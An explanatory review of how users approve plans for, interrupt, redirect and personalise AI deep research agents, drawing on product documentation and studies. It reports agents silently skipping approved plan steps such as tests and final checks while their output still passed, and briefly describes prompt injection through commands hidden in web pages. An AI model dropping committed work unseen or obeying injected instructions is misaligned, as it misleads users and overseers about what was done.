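In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan for each task and then carry it out one action at a time. The plan was part of the model's instructions, but no software enforced it. They counted a run as following the plan if it completed every checkable step in order, even if it took other actions in between.

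On three of the four sets of tasks, only 12% to 45% of runs kept the plan, depending on the model and the task. On the fourth, a set of web tasks, 42% to 68% did. Runs kept longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, 25% to 39% of runs kept plans of four or five steps, and 9% to 13% kept plans of eight to ten.

These percentages are rough. When two people checked a sample of runs by hand, the automated check agreed with them only weakly, and they agreed only weakly with each other. The standard was also strict, since an agent failed if it skipped a single step, even one that had turned out to be unnecessary. Still, the results show that giving a model a plan doesn't ensure that the model will follow it.

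A likely reason is that the plan's influence fades. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent and described its plan as advisory. The agent chooses each action based on everything in its context, which gradually fills with file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures from it and helped the agent fix more bugs. A research agent's context also fills up as it reads web pages, so reminders might help there too.

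Following a plan more closely doesn't always improve results. In a study of bug fixing, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan. Adding relevant steps early in the plan could also lower the success rate if they didn't fit the way the model usually worked. A user who adds sensible items to a research plan may therefore not improve the report, although research could differ from bug fixing.

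*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) tracked what happened to people's own additions to a plan. Sixteen developers each approved two plans for changes to a bookmark manager. They prepared one in the normal plan mode of a coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) and the other in Waypoint, the team's tool for reviewing plans. The agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision.

In the normal mode, the agents followed 11 of the 18 additions that the team could check. With Waypoint, they followed 31 of 33. This may be because Waypoint gives each commitment an identifier and instructs the agent to record evidence of meeting it, but the additions also differed between the two modes.

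Six of the seven additions that the agents missed in the normal mode concerned tests, a final check or delivery in small stages. All 32 programs still passed the team's tests of the required behaviour, so a developer who looked only at those results would not have known that the agent had skipped part of the plan. Similarly, if a user added "check each traffic figure against a second source" to a research plan and the agent didn't do it, the report might read just as well.

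Someone with a record of the run can look for such omissions. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to do this by extracting the original plan, listing each departure from it and citing the relevant steps. If the agent writes a new plan during the run, the model checks the later steps against that one. This separates explicit changes of plan, which a reader can assess, from steps the agent dropped. A ChatGPT user could make a similar, rough comparison of the approved plan and the activity history, if the history is detailed enough.

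### Whether users read the plan

A click on "Start research" doesn't show that the user examined the plan. In the version of ChatGPT that TechFinitive tested, a countdown could start the run without a click, even if the user was away.

No published study of the three products appears to have measured how often people edit research plans. Felder and colleagues asked ten software practitioners about plans for code. Six described skimming the plans, limiting their time on them or moving straight past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

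The team also cites an earlier study of another coding tool, in which engineers approved 82% of the plans. That figure could reflect good plans, careless approval or both.

Skimming the plan may be reasonable if starting again takes little time. In the Waypoint experiment, reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 8.2 minutes in the normal mode and 18.0 minutes with Waypoint, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Google told Gemini users in January 2026 that a report usually takes about 5 to 10 minutes. Research plans are much shorter than plans for code, but a user who spent eight minutes on one could have used that time to get a complete report and see what was wrong with it. Careful review makes more sense before a long or expensive run.

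A plausible plan is also weak evidence that the run will succeed. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of plans for simulated household tasks, and the ratings had a correlation of at most 0.18 with success. Spending more time with a plan does not necessarily help people understand it better, either. The developers in the Waypoint experiment felt more in control with the new tool and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did not score significantly better on a short quiz about the code and the plan they had just approved.

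## Intervening while the run is under way

Some problems appear only after the agent has started reading. A user who approved a sensible plan for the free-bus report may notice eight minutes later that most of the pages are about American cities, or remember a condition they left out. Companies often use "interrupting" for several different actions the user can take at this point.

### Stop, pause, message and takeover

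A user who stops a run may receive partial results or nothing, and any further research requires a new run. Pausing preserves the agent's work so that it can continue later from the same point, but a pause alone does not correct errors such as a misunderstood question.

A user can change the instructions during a run by adding a message, and the agent keeps the work it has already done. In the bus example, the user could write "European cities only" and the agent would continue with that limit.

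In a takeover, the user operates the agent's tools directly, usually its browser. They might log in to a newspaper archive that the agent can't enter and then hand the browser back. This can give the agent access to a source, but it doesn't change the agent's instructions.

A product can offer any of these without the others. A stop button, for example, lets a user end a bad run early but not correct it.

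### OpenAI from July 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI documented all four actions for ChatGPT agent, the agent mode it launched on 17 July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), users could interrupt at any point to clarify their instructions or change the task entirely, and the agent would continue without losing its progress. If a task seemed stuck, they could pause it, ask for a progress summary, or stop it and receive partial results. They could also take over the browser, for instance to log in to a website. The independent AI Agent Index also lists takeover, pausing and stopping in its entry *ChatGPT Agent*.

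OpenAI promised not to collect or store anything that users typed during a takeover. That protects passwords, but it presumably leaves a gap in the record of the run. If a user searched a newspaper archive by hand, for example, someone reviewing the run later might not be able to see the search terms.

For a few months, users doing research had to choose between a run they could redirect and a more thorough report. The original deep research, which remained a separate option, did not offer these controls, but OpenAI described its answers as more detailed and in-depth by default.

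On 5 November 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* that users could now interrupt long-running queries, including deep research, to add information without restarting. In OpenAI's example, a person researching bookshelves remembers that their wall is 72 inches wide and that they can't drill into it. They click "update" in the sidebar and send the new information as a message, and the model adjusts its approach.

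Before that, users had to stop the model, rewrite the request and run everything again, according to TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback*. People whose plan limited the number of prompts used up part of their allowance on each wasted run. TechRadar's account also implies that users could stop a run by then, although Every had reported that they could not in February 2025.

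The two 2025 tables that listed no mid-run intervention in ChatGPT therefore went out of date in November 2025, within weeks of the second one's publication and three months before the better-known announcement of 10 February 2026. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* reported that users commonly complained about being unable to change a request once the run began. It presented the February update as the solution, although ChatGPT had allowed mid-run intervention since November. Perhaps the November button hadn't reached everyone, or many users hadn't noticed it. Neowin also reported that users could now add new sources during a run, which the November notice doesn't mention.

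OpenAI released the February version to Plus and Pro subscribers first. It kept the older mode available for several weeks and scheduled its removal for 26 March, so anyone comparing tests from that period needs to know which version the tester used. On 5 March, OpenAI also added a similar control to ordinary chat. GPT-5.4 Thinking could show a plan at the start of its answer, and the user could redirect it while it worked.

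An OpenAI guide updated on 29 May 2026 tells users to watch live progress and the running plan, and to interrupt if they want to clarify something, narrow the scope or add sources. By late November, the deep research help page described the same controls. Users could interrupt at any time to refine the focus, and could change which sources the agent was allowed to access.

OpenAI does not mention pausing, stopping or takeover on that help page. The omission of stopping is weak evidence that users cannot stop a run, since stop buttons are so common in chatbots that OpenAI may not have thought to describe one. Takeover may not apply, because deep research reaches private material through connected apps, such as Google Drive, that the user has already authorised.

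OpenAI's examples of interruptions are a wall measurement, a narrower scope and an extra source, each of which leaves most of the earlier work useful. OpenAI gives no example in which the user withdraws a premise after the agent has based half of its research on it.

### Gemini and Grok

Google documents no way to change a Gemini Deep Research run after the user clicks "Start research". On the January 2026 help page, the next instruction after that click is to open the finished report. Google tells users they can leave the chat while they wait and Gemini will notify them when the report is ready. The page doesn't mention stopping or pausing a run either. Google announced no such feature for Deep Research in the Gemini app's *Release Notes* between September 2025 and July 2026, though it could have added one later or without an announcement.

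The API also starts with planning and then runs the research in the background. The sample code in the November 2026 version of Google's developer guide waits for each turn to finish before sending the next message, and the instructions for these steps give no way to message the agent while it is researching.

A Gemini user who spots a mistake could start a second run with a corrected request. Google limits how many research requests a user can run at once, which suggests it allows more than one. But the new run would count towards the daily limit, and the agent would have to find any useful pages from the first run again.

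Google documents more control for a separate product, Gemini Agent, which carries out multi-step tasks using apps such as Gmail and a live browser. When Google launched it on the web on 18 November 2025, for US subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, it promised that users could always pause the agent or take over. Gemini Agent can use Gemini's deep research capabilities as one of its tools. Google doesn't specify whether a pause also halts any research the agent has started.

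It is unclear whether Grok offers any of the four actions during a research run. Both 2025 tables marked it as lacking mid-run intervention, but xAI has since released new models and a multi-agent research mode, so those entries are weak evidence about late 2026. Intervention would matter more in the multi-agent mode than it did in the short DeepSearch runs of early 2025, but it would also be harder to build. If the user's message reached only the leader agent, the other agents could keep following the old instructions until the leader passed the message on.

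In the table, "no mention" means that the company's user documentation does not describe the action. The product may still offer it.

| Product | Stop | Pause | Add a message | Take over tools | Date of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | July 2025 |
| ChatGPT deep research | No mention | No mention | Yes | No mention | Late November 2026 |
| Gemini Deep Research (app) | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention | January 2026 |
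| Gemini Agent | No mention | Yes | No mention | Yes | November 2025 |
| Grok | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | – |

The first row describes ChatGPT agent at its launch. OpenAI now labels that launch post as outdated.

### How a message enters a running task

OpenAI's notices don't explain how ChatGPT incorporates a new message into a run. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes one way to do this in an open-source assistant that writes software and researches on the web.

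At each step of the agent's loop, the software sends the model the history of the task, which contains the original request, the agent's earlier actions and their results. The model replies with its next action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the history.

In Sorcar, the user can type a message at any moment. The software adds it to the history as an ordinary user message before the model's next step, without cancelling the action in progress or discarding earlier work. Sen calls the moment when the agent considers the message a "safe decision point". For example, if a message arrives while the agent is opening a web page, the agent finishes opening the page, and the model then receives the page's text and the message together.

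A message sent during a run may have to wait, because the model can't read it in the middle of a step. Opening a page usually takes seconds, but running code on a large data file could take minutes. If an agent writes its whole report in one step, a correction sent during the writing arrives too late for that draft. TechRadar wrote that ChatGPT users could watch the text change after sending an update, but OpenAI promises in its notice only that the model will adjust its approach.

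A delay before an agent reads the user's correction matters more when the agent's next action could do harm, such as sending an email. Deep research in ChatGPT uses only the "read" functions of connected apps, so an unwanted action there mostly wastes time.

Corrections may also lose their effect during very long tasks. When the history becomes too long for the model, Sorcar's agent writes a chronological summary of its work, and a new session continues from that summary. A user's correction from the earlier session may then have an effect only if the summary includes it. Even within one session, a message could lose influence as the history grows, much as approved plans did in the studies of coding agents.

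Sen compares several other products, which treat follow-up messages differently. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, distinguishes between queueing a message for later and using it to steer the current work. GitHub Copilot's cloud agent can start work from an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a request. If the user comments on the issue after assigning it, the agent doesn't receive the comment until the work has moved to a pull request, a proposed set of code changes. The user could easily believe they had corrected the agent before the correction had reached it.

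In LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, a developer chooses certain actions in advance, and the agent waits before each one until a person approves, edits or rejects it. This guarantees a check before a risky action, but it doesn't help a user who notices a problem at another time.

Developers who run the agent loop on their own computers can add a way to send the model messages during a run, because they control what it receives at each step. Google runs the loop for its hosted Deep Research agent, so developers can send that agent messages during a run only if Google provides a way.

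### An invented run, minute by minute

Suppose a user asks whether free buses reduce car traffic and approves a plan that doesn't specify a region. The run would take 20 minutes if nobody intervened, and the agent handles messages as Sen describes.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The user starts the run and turns to other work. |
| 0:00–7:00 | The agent opens 14 pages, 9 about American cities and 5 about European ones. |
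| 7:00 | From surveys in the American cities, the agent concludes that most new bus passengers used to walk. |
| 8:00 | The agent starts loading a long report from an American transport authority. The user checks the activity view and writes: "European cities only. Use measured traffic counts, not forecasts." |
| 8:40 | The report finishes loading. The software adds its text and the user's message to the history. |
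| 8:45 | The model reads both and searches for traffic counts in European cities. |
| 9:00–18:00 | The agent opens 11 more pages, all about European cities. |
| 18:00–22:00 | The agent writes the report. |

With the message, the user gets a report on the right cities after 22 minutes. Stopping the run at minute 8 and restarting with a better request would have taken 28 minutes in total, and finding the mistake in the finished report and then rerunning it would have taken 40. The message saves only six minutes over an immediate restart because the agent had done little useful work by minute 8. Most of that saving comes from not having to find the five European pages again.

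However, the message doesn't remove anything from the history. By the end, the history contains 26 pages, 10 of them about American cities, including the long report that was loading when the user sent the message. The agent may still draw on these pages even if it doesn't cite them.

The conclusion from minute 7 is a bigger problem. The agent decided that most new passengers used to walk, and that idea remains in the history after the evidence for it has become irrelevant. The agent might look for European studies that confirm it, but not for any that count drivers who switched to the bus. The finished report would then cite only European sources, and a reader couldn't tell from the citations that an American survey had shaped the search.

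Forecasts cause a similar problem. If the agent recorded a forecast as a measured result at minute 5, the instruction to use measured counts won't correct the error by itself. The agent would have to reopen the page or notice the mistake in the text it already has.

A more explicit message would probably help, such as "Set aside the American pages and anything you concluded from them." Even then, the text stays in the history and the model has to disregard it. The only sure way to remove it is to start a new run. OpenAI lets users change the permitted sources during a run, but it doesn't explain what happens to pages the agent has already read from a source they then exclude.

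Timing also affects the choice between sending a message and restarting. At minute 2, the agent has drawn few conclusions, so either option loses little work. At minute 19, the agent is already writing. It might respond to "European cities only" by deleting the American paragraphs, leaving a thin report based on whatever European evidence it had happened to find. The user would do better to ask explicitly for more research.

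### How well models absorb late information

The invented run assumes that the model accepts the correction. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues tested this assumption with mathematics and programming problems in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025). They gave each model a problem with a wrong or missing detail, then supplied the correct detail partway through its reasoning. In one task, a jury awards each band a score from 0 to *y*, and the update changes the range to 1 to *y*.

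The team first let the model reason to the end, so that they knew how long its reasoning was. They then cut this reasoning at a chosen fraction *X* of its length, between 10% and 90%, inserted the update and let the model continue from there. They measured accuracy as

A(X) = Pr[a′ = a* | X, i]

where *a′* is the model's answer after the interruption, *a** is the correct answer and *i* is the inserted text. If a model absorbed updates perfectly, its accuracy would be the same wherever the team made the cut.

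Accuracy generally fell as the update came later, by up to 60%, even though the models had been told to expect updates. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which anyone can download and run.

Wu and colleagues call the most common failure "self-doubt". The model detects that the update conflicts with the original problem, treats the update as doubtful and continues with the old version. On the jury task, one model kept switching between the two ranges. When the update came 30% of the way through, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the resulting errors. This figure is approximate because another language model classified the errors. The rate also varied a lot between models, and GPT-OSS showed very little self-doubt.

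The team fixed much of the problem by inserting a short passage after the update, in which the model states in its own voice that it has verified that the update came from the user and needs to revise its reasoning. The losses disappeared on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and shrank on competition mathematics and programming, though Qwen3 remained fragile on programming tasks. A reworded version of the passage worked about equally well.

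ChatGPT users can't write into the model's reasoning like this, so their corrections presumably arrive as separate user messages, as they do in Sorcar. Wu and colleagues also tested sending the update as a separate message, which did better than inserting the update alone into the reasoning but slightly worse than inserting it with the extra passage.

A research agent also has good reason not to trust some late instructions. Its history includes text from web pages, where attackers can hide commands, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to resist them. If a model followed every new instruction, an attacker could redirect it as easily as its user could. The software therefore has to make clear which text comes from the user. A line stating that the user has sent an update helps when it follows a genuine message, but it is dangerous when it follows text from an unknown website.

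When the team used the extra passage, interrupting a model usually took less total reasoning than restarting it. GPT-OSS did especially well on the programming tasks, where its accuracy stayed level wherever the interruption came and its total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the original amount. On the harder problems, other models saved computation but lost accuracy, so restarting with the correct information would have been slower but more reliable.

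The study also covers impatient users. When the team cut the reasoning short and demanded an answer, accuracy was generally higher the longer the model had already worked. This is encouraging for users who stop a run late and ask for partial results. When cut off early on hard problems, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual.

Asking a model to hurry was riskier. It did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones accuracy dropped by up to 30%, largely because some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. When the request came 90% of the way through, models sometimes wrote more than they otherwise would have, because they added text reflecting on the request. A user whose report is nearly finished may therefore get it sooner by not asking the agent to hurry.

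These results may not carry over to the commercial research products. The models in the main tests are small and, by late 2026, old. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 handled updates much worse than the versions with 8 and 32 billion. The problems also each had one correct answer and involved no searching, whereas a research agent can search for new evidence after a correction. Wu and colleagues couldn't run the same test on closed models because the companies' APIs don't let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning. They name deep research as a promising area for later tests.

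A ChatGPT user can roughly check whether a correction has worked by watching the activity view after sending it. If the next several searches are still about American cities, the message either hasn't reached the model yet or hasn't changed what it searches for, and the user can resend it in plainer words or start over.

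## Steering by source, passage and personal preference

A message sent during a run changes the instructions for everything that follows. Users can also steer more narrowly by limiting the agent to certain sources, asking for changes to one passage of the report, or letting the product adapt to what it has learned about them. Source limits can be the strictest of these controls because software can block the model from opening a website, whereas a preference only adds text for the model to take into account.

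### Choosing sources

In ChatGPT, users can give deep research a list of websites before a run. According to the deep research help page as it stood in late November 2026, they select "Sites" in the message box and enter the domains. ChatGPT searches only these sites if the switch labelled "Prioritize these sites, but allow full-web search" is off, and searches the whole web but gives the listed sites more weight if it is on.

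Suppose the user researching free buses lists the websites of six European statistics offices. With the switch off, they can easily check that the restriction worked by looking for citations to other websites. But the agent can't find a university study showing that drivers had moved to streets without traffic counters. A claim in the report that there is no evidence of diverted traffic would then mean only that the agent found none on those six websites.

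With the setting on, the agent could find the university study, but the user can't tell whether the setting made any difference, because OpenAI doesn't specify how much extra weight the listed sites receive. Even a report with only two official sources out of twenty would be consistent with the setting.

Users upload private files for a particular run, but ChatGPT automatically makes eligible connected apps, which can also hold private data, available. A run may therefore have access to a Google Drive account that the user connected months earlier and didn't select for that run. The agent can open only what the user could open in the app. OpenAI doesn't explain whether restricting a run to listed sites also blocks connected apps.

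Private sources also make a report harder for other people to check. If it cites an internal memo, a reader without access can see the citation but can't open the memo. In its May 2026 guide, OpenAI advises users who share a report externally to recheck its citations and remove sensitive information.

Gemini users choose kinds of sources instead of individual websites. As of January 2026, Google included Google Search by default and let users add Gmail, Drive, uploaded files and notebooks from NotebookLM, its tool for working with a collection of documents. Users could also deselect Google Search to limit the research to the sources they had picked. Reports for AI Ultra subscribers could include charts and interactive simulators, but Google turned these visuals off for any report that used Workspace services such as Gmail or Drive.

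Google added file uploads to Deep Research in May 2025. On 6 November, Payne (2025) reported in *Gemini’s Deep Research just got a lot more personal* that it could now also draw on Gmail, Drive and Chat. Google's instructions for the app don't mention a site list like ChatGPT's. A user can write "use only government statistics" in the request or the plan, but the model may not comply. The studies of coding agents found that models often skip parts of a plan. Developers can supply their own documents to Google's research agent and connect it to outside tools.

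Grok users may be more concerned about keeping a source out. xAI (2025) called the chatbot's ability to search public posts on X a "unique feature". But when The Decoder asked DeepSearch for the latest AI news, many of the 40 sources were questionable X accounts that linked to spam news sites.

It is unclear whether users of the Grok app can exclude X posts from research. xAI's July 2026 user introduction, *Welcome to Grok*, mentions neither a setting to exclude them nor a research mode. Users can ask Grok to ignore X, but this is again only an instruction to the model.

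Developers have firmer control. According to xAI's *X Search*, updated in October 2026, searching X is a separate tool that developers add to a request, so they can leave it out. If they include it, they can either limit searches to up to 20 accounts or exclude up to 20, and they can set a date range.

These filters apply when the model searches posts by keyword or by meaning, but not when it fetches a whole thread. If a developer excludes an unreliable account, the model could still read that account's replies in someone else's thread.

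For web searches, xAI lets developers allow or exclude up to five domains, while OpenAI lets them allow up to 100. xAI's limit is enough to block a few spam sites but too low for a study that draws on the websites of transport authorities in a dozen cities.

Grok users can also connect private sources such as Gmail, Google Drive and SharePoint. xAI's *Connectors* explains that Grok can use a connected service automatically whenever a question relates to it. xAI doesn't specify whether this applies to deep research.

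### Revising one passage

After the report is written, similar-looking requests can require very different amounts of work. "Shorten the section on Tallinn" needs only rewriting. "Which of these figures come from traffic counters?" requires the model to return to pages it has already read. "Add a section on Luxembourg" requires new searches, unless the model read about Luxembourg during the run.

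Google documents the most detailed controls for this. Gemini opens the report in Canvas, an editing panel beside the chat. At its launch in March 2025, Canvas let users update specific sections or the whole draft and change the tone, length or formatting. Sridhar and Selvan explained that Gemini keeps the report next to the conversation so that users can ask about a passage while reading it. Users could also add or remove sections.

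The answer to a later question depends partly on how much of the research the model can still use. In the design Sridhar described in 2025, Gemini kept the most detail about the current and previous tasks. For older tasks, it stored selected "research notes" separately and retrieved them when they seemed relevant. A user who returned to the bus report after two other investigations might therefore get a revision based on notes instead of full pages. Google hasn't said whether the current version works the same way.

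OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for versions of a report with a different scope, audience or depth. On its help page, OpenAI doesn't mention a tool for editing a single passage. Users can presumably paste the passage into a follow-up message, or download the report as a Word file and edit it there. OpenAI has an editor called Canvas but doesn't mention it in its deep research instructions. It is unclear whether Grok has any special tool for revising a research report.

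Neither Google nor OpenAI documents whether a revision starts new research, so users have to infer it. ChatGPT shows how many deep research tasks remain, and if that number drops after a request, the request presumably started a new run. If a new section on Luxembourg appears within seconds and cites no new sources, the model wrote it either from pages it had already read or from what it learned in training. The user should then check each claim against the citations, because the section may look as well researched as the rest of the report.

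Rewriting can also introduce errors, even when the model does no new research. Suppose a report states that traffic fell by 3%, "though the count covered only one month". The user asks for a shorter version, and the model keeps the figure and the citation but drops the qualification. The source still supports the figure, but the reader can no longer see that it is based on a single month.

### The banker and the general reader

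Selvan argued that the audience a user asks for should shape how the agent browses and which questions it pursues, as well as how it frames the answer. His example was due diligence on a company, the checks people make before investing in it or buying it. A general reader like himself would want to know what the company is and its strategic position, while a Goldman Sachs banker would want all the financial information, including a discounted cash flow model, which estimates a company's value from the cash it is likely to produce.

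The banker's model shows why a change of presentation isn't enough. In its basic form, the company's value *V* is

V = Σ CFₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

where *CFₜ* is the cash expected in year *t* and *r* is the discount rate, which reflects the risk and the return available elsewhere. At a rate of 10%, for example, $110 million expected in one year is worth $100 million today. To fill in the formula, the agent needs a forecast for each year and a basis for choosing the rate.

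If the agent wrote the first report from company profiles and news articles, it probably has neither the company's accounts nor forecasts based on them. If the user then asks for "a version for bankers", the agent could restate the same evidence in more financial language. To write a proper version for bankers, it would have to search the web again for the accounts and base its forecasts on them.

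Selvan presented this kind of personalisation as a future direction, and research agents in 2026 still seemed to do little of it. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues studied paired users, the agents adapted their advice far more than they adapted their research.

### Instructions, memory and behaviour

A user can state preferences once as standing instructions, which the product applies to later chats. With memory, the product itself selects details from past chats and other data. A research agent could also learn from the user's behaviour during a run, for instance by recording that they keep opening official statistics and skipping blogs.

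In ChatGPT, custom instructions probably apply to deep research. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* states that they apply to all chats, and users start deep research from within a chat. However, OpenAI doesn't mention deep research in that document, and its deep research help page mentions neither custom instructions nor memory. Subscribers to Plus and higher plans can write up to 5,000 characters of instructions, enough for fairly detailed rules about sources.

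Memory could change what a deep research agent searches for. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, updated in October 2026, says ChatGPT may use remembered details to write a more useful search query, such as a restaurant search that takes account of the user's location or diet. It doesn't specify whether the agent does the same in a deep research run.

Google's Personal Intelligence feature combines instructions, past chats and data from connected apps. It launched in January 2026 for US subscribers, and by September Google was making it available to eligible users worldwide, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* said the feature would work with every model in Gemini's menu. In March, Google's list of places where it didn't work included image generation and live voice chats, but not Deep Research. This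 suggests that Personal Intelligence works in Deep Research, but Google hasn't confirmed it.

Gemini users may also have two separate settings for Gmail. One controls whether Deep Research can use their email as a source, and the other controls whether Gemini can use it to personalise answers. Google doesn't explain how the two interact, so a user who removes Gmail from a run's sources can't be sure that their email won't influence the report.

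xAI added memory to Grok in April 2025, according to MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025). Maginative's *xAI Upgrades Grok with Personalized Memory and Custom Workspaces* described a second feature from the same period, Workspaces, in which users could group chats and files under a topic and add instructions for it. Grok can also personalise its answers using a person's activity on X. X lists the public profile, posts, engagement and interests among the data it may share with xAI for this. None of these accounts mentions DeepSearch, so it is unclear whether any of this affects research.

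The table summarises what the companies and these reports describe. The information on Grok is much older than the rest.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | For all chats | For all chats with Personal Intelligence on | Within a Workspace |
| Memory draws on | Past chats, files, connected apps | Past chats, connected apps | Past chats; X activity if allowed |
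| Reaches deep research | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| Shows what it used | Sometimes, below the response | Sometimes, in the response or on request | Unclear |
| Can be switched off | Yes | Yes, also for a single chat | Yes |
| Date of information | September–November 2026 | January–September 2026 | Spring 2025 |

Users can test whether standing instructions reach deep research by including a distinctive one, such as "give all traffic figures in vehicles per day". If several reports follow it without a reminder, deep research is receiving it. An instruction about the investigation, such as "look for critical studies first", is harder to test because the user has to check the order of the searches. A failure would also be ambiguous, since the model might have received the instruction but not followed it.

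Ye and colleagues marked all three products as lacking preference adaptation in July 2025. But ChatGPT and Gemini already had some form of memory by April 2025, when xAI presented Grok's version as catching up with them. Ye and colleagues either overlooked these features or meant something narrower by preference adaptation.

Ye and colleagues' description of their own system suggests the narrower meaning. They wanted an agent to learn, without explicit instruction, from a user's changes to search queries, choice of websites and edits to the report. What it learned would affect its later queries, choice of pages and writing. They built a separate preference agent for this purpose.

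Standing instructions don't meet this definition because the user has to write them. Memory comes closer, since ChatGPT can save details without being asked. If a user interrupts several runs to write "European cities only", memory could in principle apply that preference to later runs. Google and X also offer behavioural data, such as search history and engagement with posts, but it comes from outside the research.

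None of the three companies says its product learns from the pages a user opens in the activity view or from their edits to a finished report. Memory therefore fits the general idea of adapting to users without being told, but not the specific kind of learning that Ye and colleagues describe. Based on the available documentation, "partly" would be a fairer entry than "No" for ChatGPT and Gemini if deep research uses their memory. There isn't enough recent information to change Grok's entry.

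### Narrowing, disclosure and the off switch

Personalised research could narrow what users find without their noticing. Suppose the person researching free buses has often told ChatGPT that they campaign for free public transport. The agent might search for "how free buses reduce car traffic" instead of "effect of free buses on car traffic" and find mostly favourable studies. Even if the report cited them all accurately, the user would need to know about the studies the agent never looked for to notice the problem.

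A preference that helps with one task can do harm in another. Someone who doesn't eat meat loses nothing if a search leaves out steakhouses, but a campaigner needs to know the evidence against their position. Similarly, if the agent concentrates on strategy because Selvan's general reader doesn't usually ask about finances, the report might not mention that the company is about to run out of cash.

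OpenAI says that memory may shape search queries, so this kind of narrowing is possible, but that doesn't mean it happens often or affects deep research. The study by Liu, Zhang and colleagues is some evidence against a large effect on searches, at least for the agents they tested. It also suggests that personalisation can be hard to detect from a list of sources, since two people could receive similar lists but quite different recommendations.

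The different recommendations in that study were the right response to a relevant difference between the users, so they don't show that anyone missed something they needed.

Defenders of personalisation can argue that the products let users see their preferences and turn them off. ChatGPT may list the past chats, memories, instructions, files or emails that contributed to a response. Users can correct or delete a saved memory, or start a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized". Google says Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used from connected sources, and that users can ask if it doesn't. Gemini users can turn Personal Intelligence off for one chat or regenerate a response without it. When Grok's memory feature launched, users could view and delete individual memories, and xAI provided a separate switch for personalisation based on X.

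This answers much of the objection for standing instructions, which users wrote themselves and can reread at any time. It is a weaker answer for memory, because OpenAI acknowledges that its list may not show every factor that shaped a response, and it leaves the list out of shared conversations. A colleague who receives the bus report through a shared link therefore can't see that it drew on the campaigner's earlier chats. Even a complete list wouldn't show which searches the model would have run without the listed memories.

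If a Gemini user turns off Personal Intelligence partway through a chat, Gemini can still draw on the earlier part of that chat. Since March 2026, Gemini users have also been able to import a summary of what another AI app has stored about them, including their preferences. That summary could include the other app's mistakes.

A user who suspects that personalisation is narrowing the research can run the same question with and without it, in separate chats, and compare the search queries as well as the conclusions. This requires a second run, and a single pair of reports may differ by chance. A quicker precaution is to add a line to the research plan asking for the best evidence against the expected answer, then check the activity view for searches for that evidence.

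## Experiments with research agents that users can steer

OpenAI, Google and xAI have published little about whether steering improves a report, so most of the evidence comes from research prototypes. In a fair test, the same agent would do the same tasks with and without a user's help, and graders who didn't know which was which would compare the results. None of the prototype studies does all of this with real users. The people who built the prototypes also ran the tests. Most of the prototypes used models that were old by late 2026.

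### What users added to Deep Cognition

Ye and colleagues' Deep Cognition divides the work among a research agent, a browsing agent and a preference agent. While it is paused, the user can change the search queries, recommend a page or edit the draft.

In Ye and colleagues' user study, each of the 13 graduate students chose a question that interested them and spent up to 30 minutes working on it with Deep Cognition. They also put the question to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Gemini was the strongest of the three, but the students rated Deep Cognition higher for fine-grained interaction (4.73 against 3.27 out of 5), ease of collaboration (4.62 against 3.23) and transparency (5.00 against 4.00). They found the two systems equally inspiring.

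Ye and colleagues calculate these gaps as percentages in two ways. The lead over Gemini in fine-grained interaction is 29.2% in their abstract, where they divide the gap by the five points of the scale, and 44.6% in their results, where they divide it by Gemini's score.

Deep Cognition did less well on the quality of its reports:

| Quality of the report (out of 5) | Deep Cognition alone | Deep Cognition with a user | Gemini |
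|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 2.23 | 4.39 | 4.31 |
| Use of recent research | 2.54 | 4.54 | 4.39 |
| Coverage | 2.42 | 4.00 | 4.46 |
| Depth | 2.23 | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 2.89 | 3.77 | 4.62 |
| Helpfulness | 2.81 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Average | 2.52 | 4.10 | 4.30 |

The students' guidance greatly improved Deep Cognition's reports, but only to about the level that Gemini reached without help, so the interaction seems to have made up for a weak agent. The students also knew which system had written each report and had worked on one of the reports for up to half an hour, which may have affected their ratings.

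The paper's best-known result is a gain of 31.8 to 50.0 percentage points on hard problems. Ye and colleagues used 22 questions from BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp. Deep Cognition answered 16 correctly when four people with graduate-level knowledge worked with it. Gemini and ChatGPT each answered 9 correctly and Grok answered 5, so the gain was 31.8 points over Gemini and ChatGPT and 50.0 over Grok.

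Without a user, Deep Cognition answered 9 questions correctly, the same number as Gemini and ChatGPT, so the graduates' participation accounted for its whole gain over those two products. A second group of four people, whom Ye and colleagues describe as having middle-school-level knowledge, raised the score by one question, to 10.

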